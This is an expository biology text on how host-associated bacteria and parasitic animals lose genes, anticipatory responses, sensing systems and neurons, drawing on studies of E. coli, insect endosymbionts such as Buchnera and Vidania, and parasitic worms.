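As *E. coli* passes through a mammal's gut, it meets lactose first and maltose about three hours later. Lactose switches on the genes for digesting both sugars. *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms* (Mitchell, Romano and colleagues, 2009) found that bacteria did better on the second of two such stimuli if they had already met the first. Maltose does not switch on the genes for digesting lactose, as it might if the cell simply confused the two sugars. The link from lactose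 to the maltose genes therefore carries information about the order of events in the gut, and it counts as a small model of the environment.

The researchers then examined bacteria that had grown for months on lactose without ever receiving maltose. Weizmann USA's *Exploring the Physical World* compares this to Pavlov ringing his bell without feeding the dogs, until they stopped salivating. The bacteria had evolved to stop switching on their maltose genes in anticipation when they met lactose, but they could still sense maltose and switched the genes on when they met it.

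Neutral mutation is probably too slow to explain this loss. At the pace of Lenski's cultures, five months is only about 1,000 generations, while neutral loss of a single gene takes about a million. *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis* takes the loss as a sign that the anticipation was a disadvantage. The likely disadvantage is that cells wasted resources making maltose-digesting proteins they never used. In Lenski's populations, which also receive no maltose, mutations that shut down the maltose genes give a measurable advantage. So selection may have removed the link because acting on it wasted resources, not because storing it required many. A prediction that didn't waste resources might last far longer, because only neutral mutation would remove it.

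Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, studied a different pair of events. *E. coli* warms up when it enters a mammal's mouth and later runs short of oxygen in the gut. When they warmed the bacteria from 25°C to 37°C while keeping oxygen plentiful, the bacteria shut down many of the genes they need for using oxygen. Across the genome, the response to warming correlated with the response to losing oxygen at 0.39. The correlation between the responses to losing oxygen and to salt stress was only 0.11, so a general reaction to stress is an unlikely explanation.

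They then reversed the natural order, so that oxygen rose 40 minutes after the temperature rose and fell 40 minutes after it dropped. Bacteria that still responded to warming as if oxygen were about to fall shut down their oxygen genes just before they needed them. Within 100 generations, the population grew more than 50% faster in the warm, oxygen-rich phase. Sixteen minutes after warming, the correlation between the response to warming and the response to oxygen loss was 0.53 in the original strain and 0.19 in the evolved one. The speed of the change suggests that the cell's chemistry never required the two responses to be linked.

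This was strong selection against a prediction that had become wrong, whereas the prediction made by the bacteria on lactose had become useless and apparently reduced their fitness. In both cases, the bacteria lost or weakened a prediction because their surroundings no longer followed the pattern it was based on, not because a host or keeper had taken over a task. A host that fed its bacteria on a regular schedule could have the opposite effect by giving them a pattern worth predicting.

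The same group also used computer simulations to test how much machinery a prediction needs. In one environment, food appeared some time after either of two signals, but not if both came together. Simulated cells evolved a network with only 11 links between its molecules that switched on their feeding machinery at the right time. Prediction can therefore be simple enough for a cell with few genes.

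A bacterium can also lack a prediction because it never had it. In *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos (2022) used the distribution of seven nutrients along the gut to work out which ones should prepare the bacteria for which others. They found about two-thirds of the expected responses. Galactose, for example, is common early in the gut and should prepare the bacteria for maltose, but it switches the maltose genes off. When the researchers induced random mutations, they found mutants with the expected link, and these were 12 to 20% less fit than the normal strain, even when maltose arrived an hour after galactose. *E. coli* may never have had this prediction, because the harm would have outweighed the benefit. Claiming that a bacterium lost a prediction after moving into a host therefore requires evidence that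 its free-living ancestors made it.

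## How the genomes of endosymbionts shrink and which genes remain

The smallest known bacterial genomes belong to obligate endosymbionts, organisms that live inside a host's body or cells and cannot live outside it. Free-living bacteria typically have thousands of genes, but some bacteria in the cells of sap-sucking insects have fewer than 70 protein-coding genes with a known function. Their hosts made many of the lost genes unnecessary, but the bacteria also lost genes that were still useful.

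### From infection to near-stasis

*Arsenophonus* is a genus of bacteria that live in insects. Some strains spread by infection, while insect mothers pass others to their offspring. An inherited strain no longer has to survive outside its host, so selection weakens on the genes it needed to do so. The host's cells are rich in nutrients and protected from large swings in temperature and acidity, which makes other genes unnecessary too.

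Bacterial genomes can grow when a strain first becomes heritable. *Genome dynamics across the evolutionary transition to endosymbiosis* (Siozios, Nadal-Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) compared 38 strains. Genomes ranged from 3.65 to 5.1 million base pairs (the paired letters of DNA) in a group that had recently become heritable, and from 3.27 to 3.63 million in a closely related infectious group. Most of the extra DNA came from viruses that insert themselves into bacterial genomes and from plasmids, which are small separate pieces of DNA. The inherited strains had lost working versions of CRISPR-Cas, a defence that cuts up such invaders. Some of the new genes make proteins that bacteria inject into host cells, which may have helped the strains settle there. The main statistical comparison covered only nine strains, but several other bacteria show the same early growth. Genomes shrank later,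 in strains with a longer history of inheritance.

Inheritance also strengthens genetic drift. A mother passes only a small sample of her bacteria to each egg, so the bacteria within one insect are close relatives and selection has few differences among them to act on. Selection acts mainly between insects, because those whose bacteria function poorly leave fewer young. The effective population size, *N*ₑ, is therefore closer to the number of breeding females than to the much larger number of bacteria. As a result, slightly harmful mutations that selection would remove from a large free-living population can spread by chance.

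Siozios and colleagues looked for this effect in 188 genes that bacteria need for basic functions. All the *Arsenophonus* groups had a higher ratio of protein-changing to silent mutations than their free-living relatives, and the increase was greatest in the group that has been inherited the longest. Siozios and colleagues describe this as relaxed selection. But the bacteria still need these genes, so drift is a more likely cause than disuse.

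An endosymbiont enclosed in host cells also has few chances to obtain working genes from other bacteria. Without such exchange, harmful mutations build up irreversibly, a process called Muller's ratchet after Hermann Muller, who described it in 1964. Suppose one bacterium has a fault in gene A and another has a fault in gene B. If they could exchange DNA, some of their descendants could have working copies of both genes. Otherwise, every descendant of the first has a faulty gene A unless a rare mutation reverses the damage. Some endosymbionts do obtain genes from other bacteria. According to *Genome reduction and horizontal gene transfer in the evolution of Endomicrobia*, some bacteria living inside single-celled organisms in termite guts acquired amino acid uptake genes this way.

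The ratchet turns when the bacteria with the fewest harmful mutations die out. In a simple model, a population of *N* contains about *N*e^(−*U*/*s*) of these bacteria, where *U* is the average number of new harmful mutations per genome per generation and *s* is the harm each one does. If *U* is 0.05 and *s* is 0.01, they make up 0.67% of the population, or about 6,700 in a million and seven in 1,000. A group of 6,700 is unlikely to vanish by chance, but a group of seven can easily do so. The bacteria with one more mutation then become the least damaged, and they can disappear in the same way.

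Losing DNA repair genes speeds up genome shrinkage. In *Stochasticity, determinism, and contingency shape genome evolution of endosymbiotic bacteria* (2024), Boyd, James and colleagues studied 34 lineages of the bacterium *Sodalis* that had moved independently into feather-eating lice. Lineages with fewer genes for copying and repairing DNA had diverged further, while age explained little in the few cases the researchers could date.

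Selection on the host insects limits the ratchet, because insects with badly damaged bacteria leave few young. Boyd and colleagues point out that endosymbioses have lasted for hundreds of millions of years, and suggest that large insect populations limit the damage. They also found a lower ratio of protein-changing to silent mutations in the lineages that had diverged most, which suggests that selection on the remaining genes had become stronger.

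Broken genes (pseudogenes) eventually disappear because of deletion bias, the tendency of mutations in bacteria to remove more DNA than they add. This bias is a property of mutation, not a result of relaxed selection or drift, but it shrinks a genome only where selection does not preserve the DNA. In *Arsenophonus*, pseudogenes were rare in the infectious strains and the obligate endosymbionts, and most common in inherited strains at an intermediate stage. This fits with genes breaking soon after hosts begin to inherit the bacteria, and deletions removing the remains later.

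Gene loss then slows, because most of the remaining genes are essential to the bacterium or its host. *Two male-killing Wolbachia from Drosophila birauraia that are closely related* notes that the structure of the *Buchnera* genome has hardly changed in 100 million years, although its gene sequences have diverged greatly.

The genomes of old endosymbionts can still decay quickly. *Walczuchella* has lived in giant scale insects, which feed on sap, for about 150 million years. In *Accelerated Pseudogenization in the Ancient Endosymbionts of Giant Scale Insects*, Choi, Palanichamy and colleagues (2025) classed between 10% and 27% of its protein-coding sequences as pseudogenes, depending on the host species. The figure for other old endosymbionts is usually below 5%. *Walczuchella* has lost nearly all its DNA repair genes and two genes for copying DNA, which may have raised its mutation rate.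 Its hosts have also acquired other bacteria, which may have made some of its genes redundant. Choi and colleagues suspect both causes contributed, but they cannot tell from the genomes how much each did.

### Which genes remain

The louse bacteria help to show which genes remain because they are needed and which remain by chance, because the same kind of bacterium moved into similar hosts many times. The lice eat feathers, which are mostly protein and so supply amino acids but few vitamins. Boyd and colleagues found that the bacteria had generally lost their genes for making amino acids and kept those for making B vitamins. A free-living relative has 3,932 protein-coding genes on its chromosome, and only 298 of them still work in all the louse bacteria.

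Other losses differed between lineages, particularly where two sets of genes could do the same job, as in respiration and DNA repair. If a lineage loses one set by chance, the other becomes indispensable. A lineage may therefore lack a gene that its relatives need to survive, even though they all live in similar conditions.

Sap, by contrast, contains too little of the essential amino acids, which animals cannot make for themselves, and the endosymbionts of sap-feeding insects have tended to keep the genes for making them. *Parallel evolution of Bacteroidota as long-term endosymbionts of insects* (Choi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten lineages of related bacteria that had independently moved into scale insects. Their genomes ranged from 174,000 to 1.6 million base pairs. All shared 114 protein-coding genes, of which 75% are for copying DNA or turning genes into proteins and 20% are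 for making amino acids. Related bacteria in some wood-eating beetles have lost many of these amino-acid genes. One has mainly kept the pathway for the starting materials of tyrosine, which hardens the beetle's outer skeleton.

The most extreme losses are in the bacteria of planthoppers, another group of sap-feeding insects. In *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses*, Michalik, Franco and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 149 planthopper species in 19 families. Planthoppers inherited two bacteria, *Sulcia* and *Vidania*, from their common ancestor, and the insects and bacteria have diversified together for about 263 million years. The researchers found *Vidania* in 87 of the species, usually alongside *Sulcia*.

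Researchers compared more than 60 complete genomes each of *Sulcia* and *Vidania* and worked out which genes the ancestors of these bacteria must have had. The ancestral *Sulcia* had at least 164 genes with known functions and made three essential amino acids for its host. The ancestral *Vidania* had at least 169, including 43 for making seven other essential amino acids. Since then, many lineages have lost genes, and apparently none has gained any.

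Host-serving genes disappeared at a different rate from the rest. *Sulcia* has kept all but one of its genes for making amino acids in every species, and in most planthoppers the host or *Vidania* has the exception instead. The genes that both bacteria lost most often encode aminoacyl-tRNA synthetases, enzymes that attach amino acids to the molecules that carry them to the ribosome, where the cell assembles its proteins. No cell can make proteins without these enzymes, so bacteria that have lost their own must have a replacement, probably from the host.

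The genomes of two *Vidania* strains have shrunk much further than the rest. The strain in *Saccharosydne* has a genome of 50,141 base pairs with 68 protein-coding genes of known function, and the one in *Malenia bosnica* has 52,460 base pairs with 62. Their hosts belong to two superfamilies that separated about 263 million years ago, and each genome shrank independently from an ancestral genome about three times its size. Yet the two ended up with nearly the same genes. Both strains can still make phenylalanine but have lost the pathways for the other six amino acids. Neither has any aminoacyl-tRNA synthetases, and more than half of the identified protein-coding genes in each encode parts of the ribosome.

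Insects convert phenylalanine into tyrosine, which they need to harden and darken their outer skeleton. Selection has preserved the bacterium's ability to make phenylalanine, while many of the genes for its own upkeep have been lost. The bacterium has also kept its ribosomes, because it needs them to make the enzymes that produce phenylalanine.

Selection can even expand such a function. *Ecological and Temporal Constraints in the Evolution of Bacterial Genomes* reports that *Buchnera* has gained extra copies of its genes for making the amino acids tryptophan and leucine.

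Part of the pattern arises because researchers can study only the partnerships that lasted long enough. A bacterium that stops supplying what its host needs may die out with the host, or the host may acquire a replacement. In every planthopper that had lost both *Sulcia* and *Vidania*, Michalik and colleagues found fungi from a group known to replace such bacteria. A survey of living endosymbionts will therefore include few that failed at their selected function, however often such failures have happened.

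### What the host takes over

Michalik and colleagues note that the smallest artificial bacterial genome that can support growth in a rich medium has 531,000 base pairs. The artificial cell receives its nutrients but has to build and run itself. The smallest *Vidania* genome is less than a tenth of that size, so hosts must do far more for these bacteria than feed them.

*How do bacterial endosymbionts work with so few genes?* (McCutcheon, Garber and colleagues, 2024) reports that almost all endosymbionts with genomes smaller than about 400,000 base pairs have lost the ability to build their own envelope, the membranes and wall around the cell, and to control what crosses it. Below about 200,000 base pairs, they also start to lose genes for translation, the process of making proteins from genetic instructions, which are otherwise among the last to go. These include some genes for ribosomal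 proteins, for the tRNAs that carry amino acids to the ribosome, and for aminoacyl-tRNA synthetases, the enzymes that load the tRNAs. Many of these endosymbionts have also lost the proteins that switch genes on and off.

The membranes are still visible under the microscope, and the host probably supplies them, as it does for its mitochondria, which descend from bacteria and produce energy in animal cells. Researchers have also found proteins made by aphids and mealybugs inside their endosymbionts. But nobody knows how these proteins get in, how amino acids cross the two innermost membranes of a bacterium that cannot make transporters, or what replaces the missing synthetases. Hosts already make synthetases for their mitochondria and might send some of those to the bacteria.

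Endosymbionts function poorly despite what their hosts supply. McCutcheon and colleagues cite evidence that the proteins of endosymbionts are less stable than those of free-living relatives, and that the bacteria tolerate heat less well than their insect hosts do. Many endosymbionts make large amounts of chaperones, proteins that help other proteins fold, and this probably compensates for some of the damage.

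In *Zinderia*, an endosymbiont with a genome just over 200,000 base pairs long, three amino acids make up nearly half of all protein, compared with about 15% in an average bacterium. Most bacteria from very hot or acidic places have less unusual proteins. The inside of an insect cell is a mild environment, so McCutcheon and colleagues suggest that mutation and drift can distort proteins more than harsh physical conditions do.

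### When the host gets its nutrients elsewhere

A function lasts only while selection maintains it. *Vidania* lost the most genes in five planthopper lineages, four of which had also lost *Sulcia* entirely. The table compares the ancestral *Vidania* with three strains that have much smaller genomes.

| | Ancestor (estimated) | In *Saccharosydne* | In *Malenia bosnica* | In *Meenoplus skotinophilus* |
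|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome size in base pairs | About 150,000 | 50,141 | 52,460 | 84,795 |
| Essential amino acids it makes | Seven | Phenylalanine | Phenylalanine | Lysine |
| Other bacteria with genes for essential amino acids | *Sulcia* | *Tokpelaia* and *Sodalis* | *Sphingomonas* | None found for the lost pathways |
| Host's way of life | Feeds on sap | Feeds on sap | Young feed on fungi | Lives in caves |

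The bacterium *Tokpelaia* arrived more recently in *Saccharosydne* and has a genome of about 680,000 base pairs. Ma, Michalik and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting Genomic Trajectories of Bartonellaceae Symbionts of Planthoppers*, found that it has complete pathways for making lysine, histidine and threonine, which *Vidania* once made there. It also has parts of the pathways for the three amino acids that *Sulcia* used to supply. Together, *Tokpelaia* and *Sodalis* replace most of the amino acid production that the older symbionts lost.

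The order of events is unclear. *Tokpelaia* may have made the older bacteria's genes redundant, or it may have taken over functions they had already lost. Relaxed selection explains the losses in the first case, but drift could have caused them in the second. Michalik and colleagues say that they would need to sample more closely related species to establish the order.

A change of diet can allow endosymbionts to lose genes, as a new partner can. *Malenia bosnica* belongs to a family whose young feed on fungi, and in most other members of that family the researchers found no replacement for many of the lost genes. The fungi may supply the missing amino acids, although another bacterium might supply them from a part of the body that the researchers did not sample.

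The cave-dwelling insect *Meenoplus skotinophilus* has the only *Vidania* in the survey that cannot make phenylalanine. Michalik and colleagues suspect that the insect no longer needs a hard, dark outer skeleton in caves. This guess is based on one species, but it fits the idea that an endosymbiont's function changes with its host's needs.

Ma and colleagues also found a strain of *Tokpelaia* in another planthopper. Its genome has only 158,000 base pairs and no genes for making essential amino acids. Every other known insect endosymbiont with a genome of that size has some. The strain has kept genes for producing energy and for assembling iron–sulphur clusters, small structures that many enzymes need. It may serve its host in some other way, or it may not be an insect endosymbiont at all. The sample contained traces of a fungus that infects planthoppers, and the bacterium could live in that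 fungus.

### Small genomes without a host

Biologists call genome reduction "streamlining" when it results from selection for cells that need fewer resources. Streamlining is the usual explanation for the small genomes of the free-living SAR11 bacteria. In 2005, Stephen Giovannoni and colleagues published the genome of one SAR11 bacterium, *Pelagibacter ubique*. The genome has about 1.3 million base pairs and 1,354 protein-coding genes, typically separated by only three base pairs. The researchers found no pseudogenes or inserted viruses.

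Streamlining leaves a different set of genes than decay inside a host does. *Pelagibacter* has lost most of its duplicate genes and spare DNA, but it still has genes for making all 20 amino acids in its proteins, and it builds its own envelope. The smallest *Vidania* genome has lost most of what a cell needs to live alone. *Pelagibacter* has 26 times as much DNA as this *Vidania*, and McCutcheon and colleagues note that almost all bacteria with genomes under a million base pairs live in or on other organisms.

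Streamlining requires very large populations, in which selection can favour even a tiny saving. SAR11's populations may not always have been that large. Haiwei Luo and colleagues reported in 2017 that several ocean lineages with small genomes had an excess of mutations that drastically change a protein, compared with relatives that have larger genomes. They took this as a sign that drift was stronger when the genomes shrank, but called for independent evidence before concluding that drift was the main cause.

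*Pelagibacter* is not fully self-sufficient either. In 2008 James Tripp and colleagues showed that SAR11 bacteria cannot use sulphate, the main form of sulphur in seawater, and need sulphur compounds that other plankton release. Most ocean bacteria can use sulphate, so SAR11 has probably lost this ability, because the waste of other plankton supplied what it needed.

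## Loss of sensing and regulation in bacteria and animals that live in hosts

Endosymbionts have lost most of the genes that bacteria use to sense their surroundings and to control their other genes. This may be because a bacterium inside a host has little to detect. But bacteria with small genomes tend to have few sensors, and so do some free-living microbes, so the host may not be the direct cause.

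### How bacteria sense

The simplest bacterial sensors, called one-component systems, are single proteins that bind both a signal molecule and DNA. LacI, for example, binds to DNA at the lactose genes of *E. coli* and keeps them off until a sugar made from lactose binds to it, which causes it to release the DNA.

A two-component system uses two proteins to detect a signal and respond to it. The first, a histidine kinase, usually spans the cell membrane. When its outer part detects a signal, its inner part attaches a phosphate group to itself, then transfers that group to the second protein, the response regulator, which typically switches genes on or off.

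Chemotaxis, or movement towards or away from chemicals, relies on a related system. *The cognitive cell* (Lyon, 2015) reports that an *E. coli* cell has more than 10,000 chemoreceptors. These control a kinase, which passes phosphate to a protein that changes the direction in which the cell's propellers, called flagella, rotate. Enzymes also add and remove methyl groups on the receptors, adjusting them to recent conditions. The cell can therefore compare the amount of food now with the amount a few seconds ago, and keep swimming if the amount is rising.

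A sigma factor is a detachable part of the enzyme that copies genes into RNA. It determines which genes the enzyme copies, so it can control many genes at once. When heat damages proteins in *E. coli*, the cell makes more of one sigma factor, which directs the enzyme to genes for refolding or destroying damaged proteins.

Many bacteria also use cyclic di-GMP, a small molecule that enzymes make or break down in response to signals. Its level helps determine whether a cell swims or settles on a surface.

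### Does *Buchnera* have fewer sensors than its size predicts?

*A census of membrane-bound and intracellular signal transduction proteins in bacteria* (Galperin, 2005) counted signalling proteins in the genomes of 167 species of bacteria and archaea (single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria). The census covered histidine kinases, chemotaxis receptors, the enzymes that make and break down cyclic di-GMP, and two other groups of enzymes. It left out one-component systems and response regulators.

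The number of signalling proteins grew roughly as the square of genome size, with a fitted exponent of 2.03, so a genome twice as long has about four times as many signalling proteins. Galperin tentatively explains this by the number of possible interactions a cell has to manage between its parts, such as enzymes, which also grows as the square of the number of parts.

To compare species of different sizes, Galperin proposed an index, half-jokingly called "bacterial IQ":

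index = 50,000 × √(*n* − 5) / *L*,

where *n* is the number of signalling proteins and *L* is the length of the genome in kilobases (thousands of base pairs). *Mannheimia succiniciproducens*, a bacterium from the stomach of cattle, has seven signalling proteins and a genome of 2,314 kilobases. Its index is 50,000 × √2 / 2,314, or about 31. It would need about 26 signalling proteins to reach 100.

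Galperin suggests that *Mannheimia* needs few sensors because the rumen, the first chamber of the stomach, is constant and rich in nutrients. But *Wolinella succinogenes*, which also lives in the rumen and has a genome of similar size, had the highest index in the census. Free-living organisms can also have a low index. *Sulfolobus solfataricus*, which lives in hot acidic springs, has nine signalling proteins out of 2,977 proteins and an index of about 33. Its index may be somewhat too low because the census left out some possible signalling proteins that only archaea have.

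The index is undefined for genomes with fewer than six signalling proteins, so it cannot be used for *Buchnera*, but the square law can. *E. coli* can stand in for *Buchnera*'s free-living ancestor, with a genome of about 4,600 kilobases and roughly 70 signalling proteins. One of the larger *Buchnera* genomes is about 640 kilobases, or 14% of the size of *E. coli*'s. Since 0.14² is about 0.02, a bacterium whose genome shrank this much should keep about 2% of its signalling proteins, or roughly one.

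The same law holds for histidine kinases counted alone. *E. coli* has 30, so the law predicts about 0.6 for *Buchnera*. If genomes of this size have 0.6 on average and the number varies at random, more than half will have none. *Buchnera* has none, so its loss of two-component sensors is no greater than its genome size predicts.

This test is partly circular, because the census includes parasites and endosymbionts. Galperin took one genome from nearly every species sequenced by the end of 2004, and researchers had sequenced *Buchnera* by then. Losses in such bacteria helped to determine the line that makes those losses look normal. A fairer test would fit the line to free-living species alone and extend it down to 640 kilobases, but few free-living bacteria have genomes close to that size.

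Even if the fit were perfect, the host could still have caused the loss of sensors indirectly, by making the enzymes they controlled unnecessary. Life in a host is the main reason *Buchnera*'s genome is small.

### What *Buchnera* still regulates

*Buchnera*'s genome supports this indirect explanation. Bacteria mostly regulate the genes for breaking down food, because the available food changes. Brinza and colleagues report that *E. coli* regulates 83% of its genes for breaking substances down, compared with 40% of its genes for building them up. *Buchnera* has only 9% of *E. coli*'s breakdown pathways, and it lost much of its regulation along with the other pathways.

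By these figures, the lost pathways cannot explain all of the lost regulation. Suppose the ancestor had 100 breakdown genes, 83 of them regulated, and 100 building genes, 40 of them regulated, for an overall share of 62%. If *Buchnera* had kept nine breakdown genes and all 100 building genes, with their regulation intact, the share would have fallen only to about 44%. But *Buchnera* has almost no regulators for particular genes, so many of the genes it kept must have lost their regulation too.

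*Buchnera* has kept two of the six sigma factors that the common ancestor it shares with *E. coli* probably had. One directs the copying of ordinary genes and the other handles the response to heat. All five strains that Brinza and colleagues studied lack the other four, so *Buchnera* probably lost them before the strains separated. It has also lost the genes for making ppGpp, a molecule that many bacteria use to signal that they are starving.

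Some regulation may remain in less familiar forms. *Buchnera* has the enzyme AlaS, which in *E. coli* also controls its own gene according to the supply of the amino acid alanine. Brinza and colleagues suggest that such dual-function enzymes might partly replace the missing sensors. *Buchnera* also has proteins that bend and coil DNA, which can make many genes slightly more or less active. But nobody had measured whether this coiling changes with conditions, so its role in regulation was still a guess.

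Differences between *Buchnera* strains suggest that variable conditions preserve regulation. Only the strain from the greenbug, a cereal aphid, has an intact copy of *metR*, the methionine regulator. Nancy Moran and colleagues proposed that this aphid's diet varies more in its level of a sulphur compound that *Buchnera* uses to make methionine. The strains from the greenbug and another widespread, successful aphid have also kept the most DNA-coiling proteins. Brinza and colleagues think these two strains may face more varied conditions, but a comparison of five strains is weak evidence for that.

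The host controls some things that a free-living bacterium would control for itself. *Evolution and ontogeny of bacteriocytes in insects* (Alarcón, Polo and colleagues, 2022) describes how insects adjust the number of their endosymbionts to their age, sex and diet. Grain weevils, for instance, make a small protein that stops their bacteria from dividing.

#### Heat

*Buchnera*'s response to heat is weak because heating the aphid raises the activity of only five heat-shock genes. Many other genes that *E. coli* switches on in the heat are always highly active in *Buchnera*, which probably helps to compensate for its unstable proteins. *Buchnera* has lost the ability to switch these genes on when needed but still has the protection they provide.

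*Aphid Thermal Tolerance Is Governed by a Point Mutation in Bacterial Symbionts* (Dunbar, Wilson and colleagues, 2007) describes the loss of one of the five remaining responses. The gene *ibpA* makes a small protein that helps to protect other proteins from heat. Four hours at 35°C raised the gene's activity 25- to 42-fold in two laboratory lines of pea aphid, but hardly changed it in a third. The bacteria in the third line were missing a single letter from the stretch of DNA where the heat sigma factor binds, which shortened a run of eleven As to ten.

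The researchers then compared aphids whose bacteria differed only in this letter. When heated for four hours at two days old, most aphids with the mutant bacteria had no young. As adults, they had less than 0.1% as many bacteria as unheated aphids, while heated aphids with normal bacteria had about 30%. At a constant 15°C or 20°C, however, aphids with the mutant bacteria produced young faster than those with normal bacteria.

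The mutation had spread twice in about six years through laboratory colonies kept in cool conditions. It was also present in 13% of the wild aphids sampled, including some from Wisconsin and New York but none from Arizona or Utah. Such runs of a single DNA letter mutate often, which helps explain why the same change recurred. Its advantage in cool conditions probably helped it spread.

This looks like selection for loss, even though the host had not taken over the lost function. Aphids do not keep a steady body temperature, and one that falls from its plant may land in air 5 to 25°C hotter. The bacteria depended on their hosts as much as before, but their heat response became a disadvantage because the laboratory was always cool.

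#### Leucine

*Buchnera* responds more strongly to its host's need for leucine, one of the amino acids it makes for the aphid. In pea aphids, the genes specific to making leucine are on a plasmid, a small separate piece of DNA. *Multimodal dynamic response of the Buchnera aphidicola pLeu plasmid* reports an experiment on aphids raised on artificial diets with no leucine, a normal amount, or three times the normal amount.

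When aphids ate a diet without leucine, the *Buchnera* genes for making it became more active within 12 hours. Their activity peaked after about a day and was back to normal by day seven. With extra leucine, activity fell within 12 hours and later recovered. After two days without leucine, *Buchnera* also had 51% more copies of the piece of DNA that carries these genes than it did in aphids on the normal diet.

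Over the week, aphids fed no leucine made almost three times as much of it as aphids on the normal diet. Yet the researchers found no change in gene activity when they first measured it on day seven, and saw the response only when they checked earlier time points. Weak responses in other experiments on *Buchnera* may therefore be partly due to when researchers took their measurements.

The leucine response counts as sensing, as defined earlier, because it follows a present shortage. The daily changes in sap, including its leucine, are regular, so *Buchnera* could in principle predict them. The experiment changed the diet only once, so it could not show whether *Buchnera* does.

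### Sensing in different habitats

Comparing relatives with similar genomes and different habitats is a better way to separate the effects of habitat and genome size. *Evolutionary Principles of Bacterial Signaling Capacity and Complexity* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) does this for the Campylobacterota. The oldest branches of this group live only at hot vents on the deep-sea floor. Later branches spread through the ocean and other waters, and some of their descendants moved into animals. These include *Helicobacter pylori*, which causes stomach ulcers, and *Campylobacter jejuni*, a common cause of food poisoning.

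Genomes in the group range from 1.4 to about 3.5 million base pairs. By the square law, the largest should have about six times as many signalling proteins as the smallest. The actual differences are much greater:

| | Vent specialists | Free-living generalists | Bacteria living in animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histidine kinases | About 10 or fewer | Up to 79 | About 10 or fewer |
| Enzymes for cyclic di-GMP | Generally more than 20 | Up to 137 | Far fewer, in some species none |
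| Sets of chemotaxis genes | Usually one | Often several | One or none |

*Sulfurimonas gotlandica*, a free-living generalist, has 137 enzymes for cyclic di-GMP, while other species of its genus have about 30 to 40. Its genome is not much larger than theirs, so genome size leaves much of the variation in the number of these enzymes unexplained. The range of habitats a species occupies fits that variation better.

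The vent specialists and the bacteria in animals have similarly few histidine kinases, but for different reasons. The vent specialists represent the group's early way of life and probably never had many. The generalists gained more as they spread, partly by taking up whole sets of genes from other bacteria. Only the lineages that then moved into animals went from many kinases to few. Comparing living species without using their family tree would not reveal this difference.

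Mo and colleagues suggest that unneeded sensors cost energy, which would mean selection for loss. But the gene counts fit relaxed selection equally well.

*H. pylori* and *C. jejuni* still have a full set of chemotaxis genes because they still swim. Species of *Sulfurovum* live fixed in films at deep-sea vents or on the surface of animals, and have neither flagella nor chemotaxis genes. The sensors a bacterium keeps depend on what it still does, as well as on how much its surroundings vary.

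### The nervous systems of parasitic animals

Orthonectids are tiny worms that parasitise marine invertebrates, and some have fewer neurons than almost any other animal with a nervous system. In *Extreme Genome and Nervous System Streamlining in the Invertebrate Parasite Intoshia variabili*, Slyusarev, Starunov and colleagues (2020) found only two neurons in the male of a species that lives in a flatworm. The female has four, and also has a sense organ made of three cells. The free-living roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a standard laboratory animal, has 302 neurons.

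*Intoshia variabili* also had the smallest genome then known in any animal, with 15.3 million base pairs and 5,120 protein-coding genes. It lacks about half of the known genes for developing neurons, guiding their fibres and connecting them. Orthonectids belong with the annelids, the group that includes earthworms and leeches, and *Rare Evolutionary Events Support the Phylogenetic Placement of Orthonectida Within Annelida* adds evidence from their mitochondrial DNA. Annelids generally have a brain and a nerve cord, so orthonectids have almost certainly lost most of their ancestors' nervous system.

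It is less clear that the host's care caused the loss. The parasitic stage is a shapeless mass inside the flatworm, and the neurons belong to the adults, which leave the host to mate. The adults have no gut, so they do not need to find food, but they still have to move and find mates in the sea.

Small body size is another possible cause. A female *I. variabili* is 0.08 millimetres long and a male 0.035, which leaves little room for neurons. A larger relative, *Intoshia linei*, has six neurons in each sex, and Slyusarev and colleagues attribute the lower number in *I. variabili* to its smaller body. Parasitism may have led to small bodies, which led to small nervous systems, but that is different from a brain decaying because a host took over its functions.

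#### Tapeworms

Tapeworms have lost the gut and live on food that their hosts have already digested, but they still have a brain. *The interplay of helminthic neuropeptides and proteases in parasite survival* describes a cluster of nerve cells in the adult's head, from which nerve cords run down the body. *An examination of nervous system revealed unexpected immunoreactivity* found brain lobes, joined by further neurons, even in the larvae of two species of broad tapeworm.

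Neurons also differ between the stages of a single tapeworm's life. The first larva of the fox tapeworm, *Echinococcus multilocularis*, stays in its egg until an animal swallows it, then bores through the gut wall with six hooks. The paper *Echinococcus multilocularis (Cestoda, Cyclophyllidea, Taeniidae)* describes two nerve cells in this larva. Koziol, Krohne and Brehm (2013), in *Anatomy and development of the larval nervous system in Echinococcus multilocularis*, explain that the larva grows into a mass of cysts in the liver of a rodent or, by accident, a person. Small heads form inside the cysts and can attach to the gut of a dog or fox that eats the rodent.

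According to *Serotonin stimulates Echinococcus multilocularis larval development*, researchers have found nerve cells that use the messenger serotonin in these heads but have not reported any in the cyst walls. The cysts and heads have the same genes and depend on the same host, but the heads must soon move and attach in a new animal, while the cysts only have to grow. This is a difference in development, not an evolutionary loss, but it shows that a dependent animal can build neurons for the stage that uses them.

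Genome size is a poor guide to how much parasitic animals have lost. *Comparative genomics reveals adaptive evolution of Asian tapeworm* reports that the beef tapeworm and a close relative each have a genome of about 169 million base pairs and some 13,000 genes. That is more DNA than *C. elegans* has, but far fewer genes. *The evolution of parasitism in Nematoda* notes that the largest roundworm genomes then known belonged to parasites. In *What helminth genomes have taught us about parasite evolution*, Zarowiecki and Berriman (2014) found that parasitic flatworms had lost many metabolic abilities that parasitic roundworms had kept, and that the genomes of worms that became parasites independently have little in common.

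#### Roundworms that meet the outside world

Roundworms allow a closer comparison because many lineages became parasites independently and spend different amounts of time outside a host. *The Caenorhabditis chemoreceptor gene families* (Thomas and Robertson, 2008) reports that *C. elegans* has about 1,300 genes for the receptor proteins that sense chemicals, along with 400 broken ones. Filarial worms, which mosquitoes carry between hosts, have only 30 to 100 each, according to *Genetic and functional diversification of chemosensory pathway receptors in mosquito-borne filarial nematodes*.

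Other parasites fall in between. *Pelodera*, a review of a genus of roundworms, describes how parasites have lost more chemoreceptors the less they are exposed to the world outside their hosts. Filarial worms, whipworms and *Trichinella*, which passes from host to host in infected meat, have the fewest. Hookworms have kept a large share of their receptors. The adults depend on a host for blood, but the young live in soil and have to survive there until they find a host.

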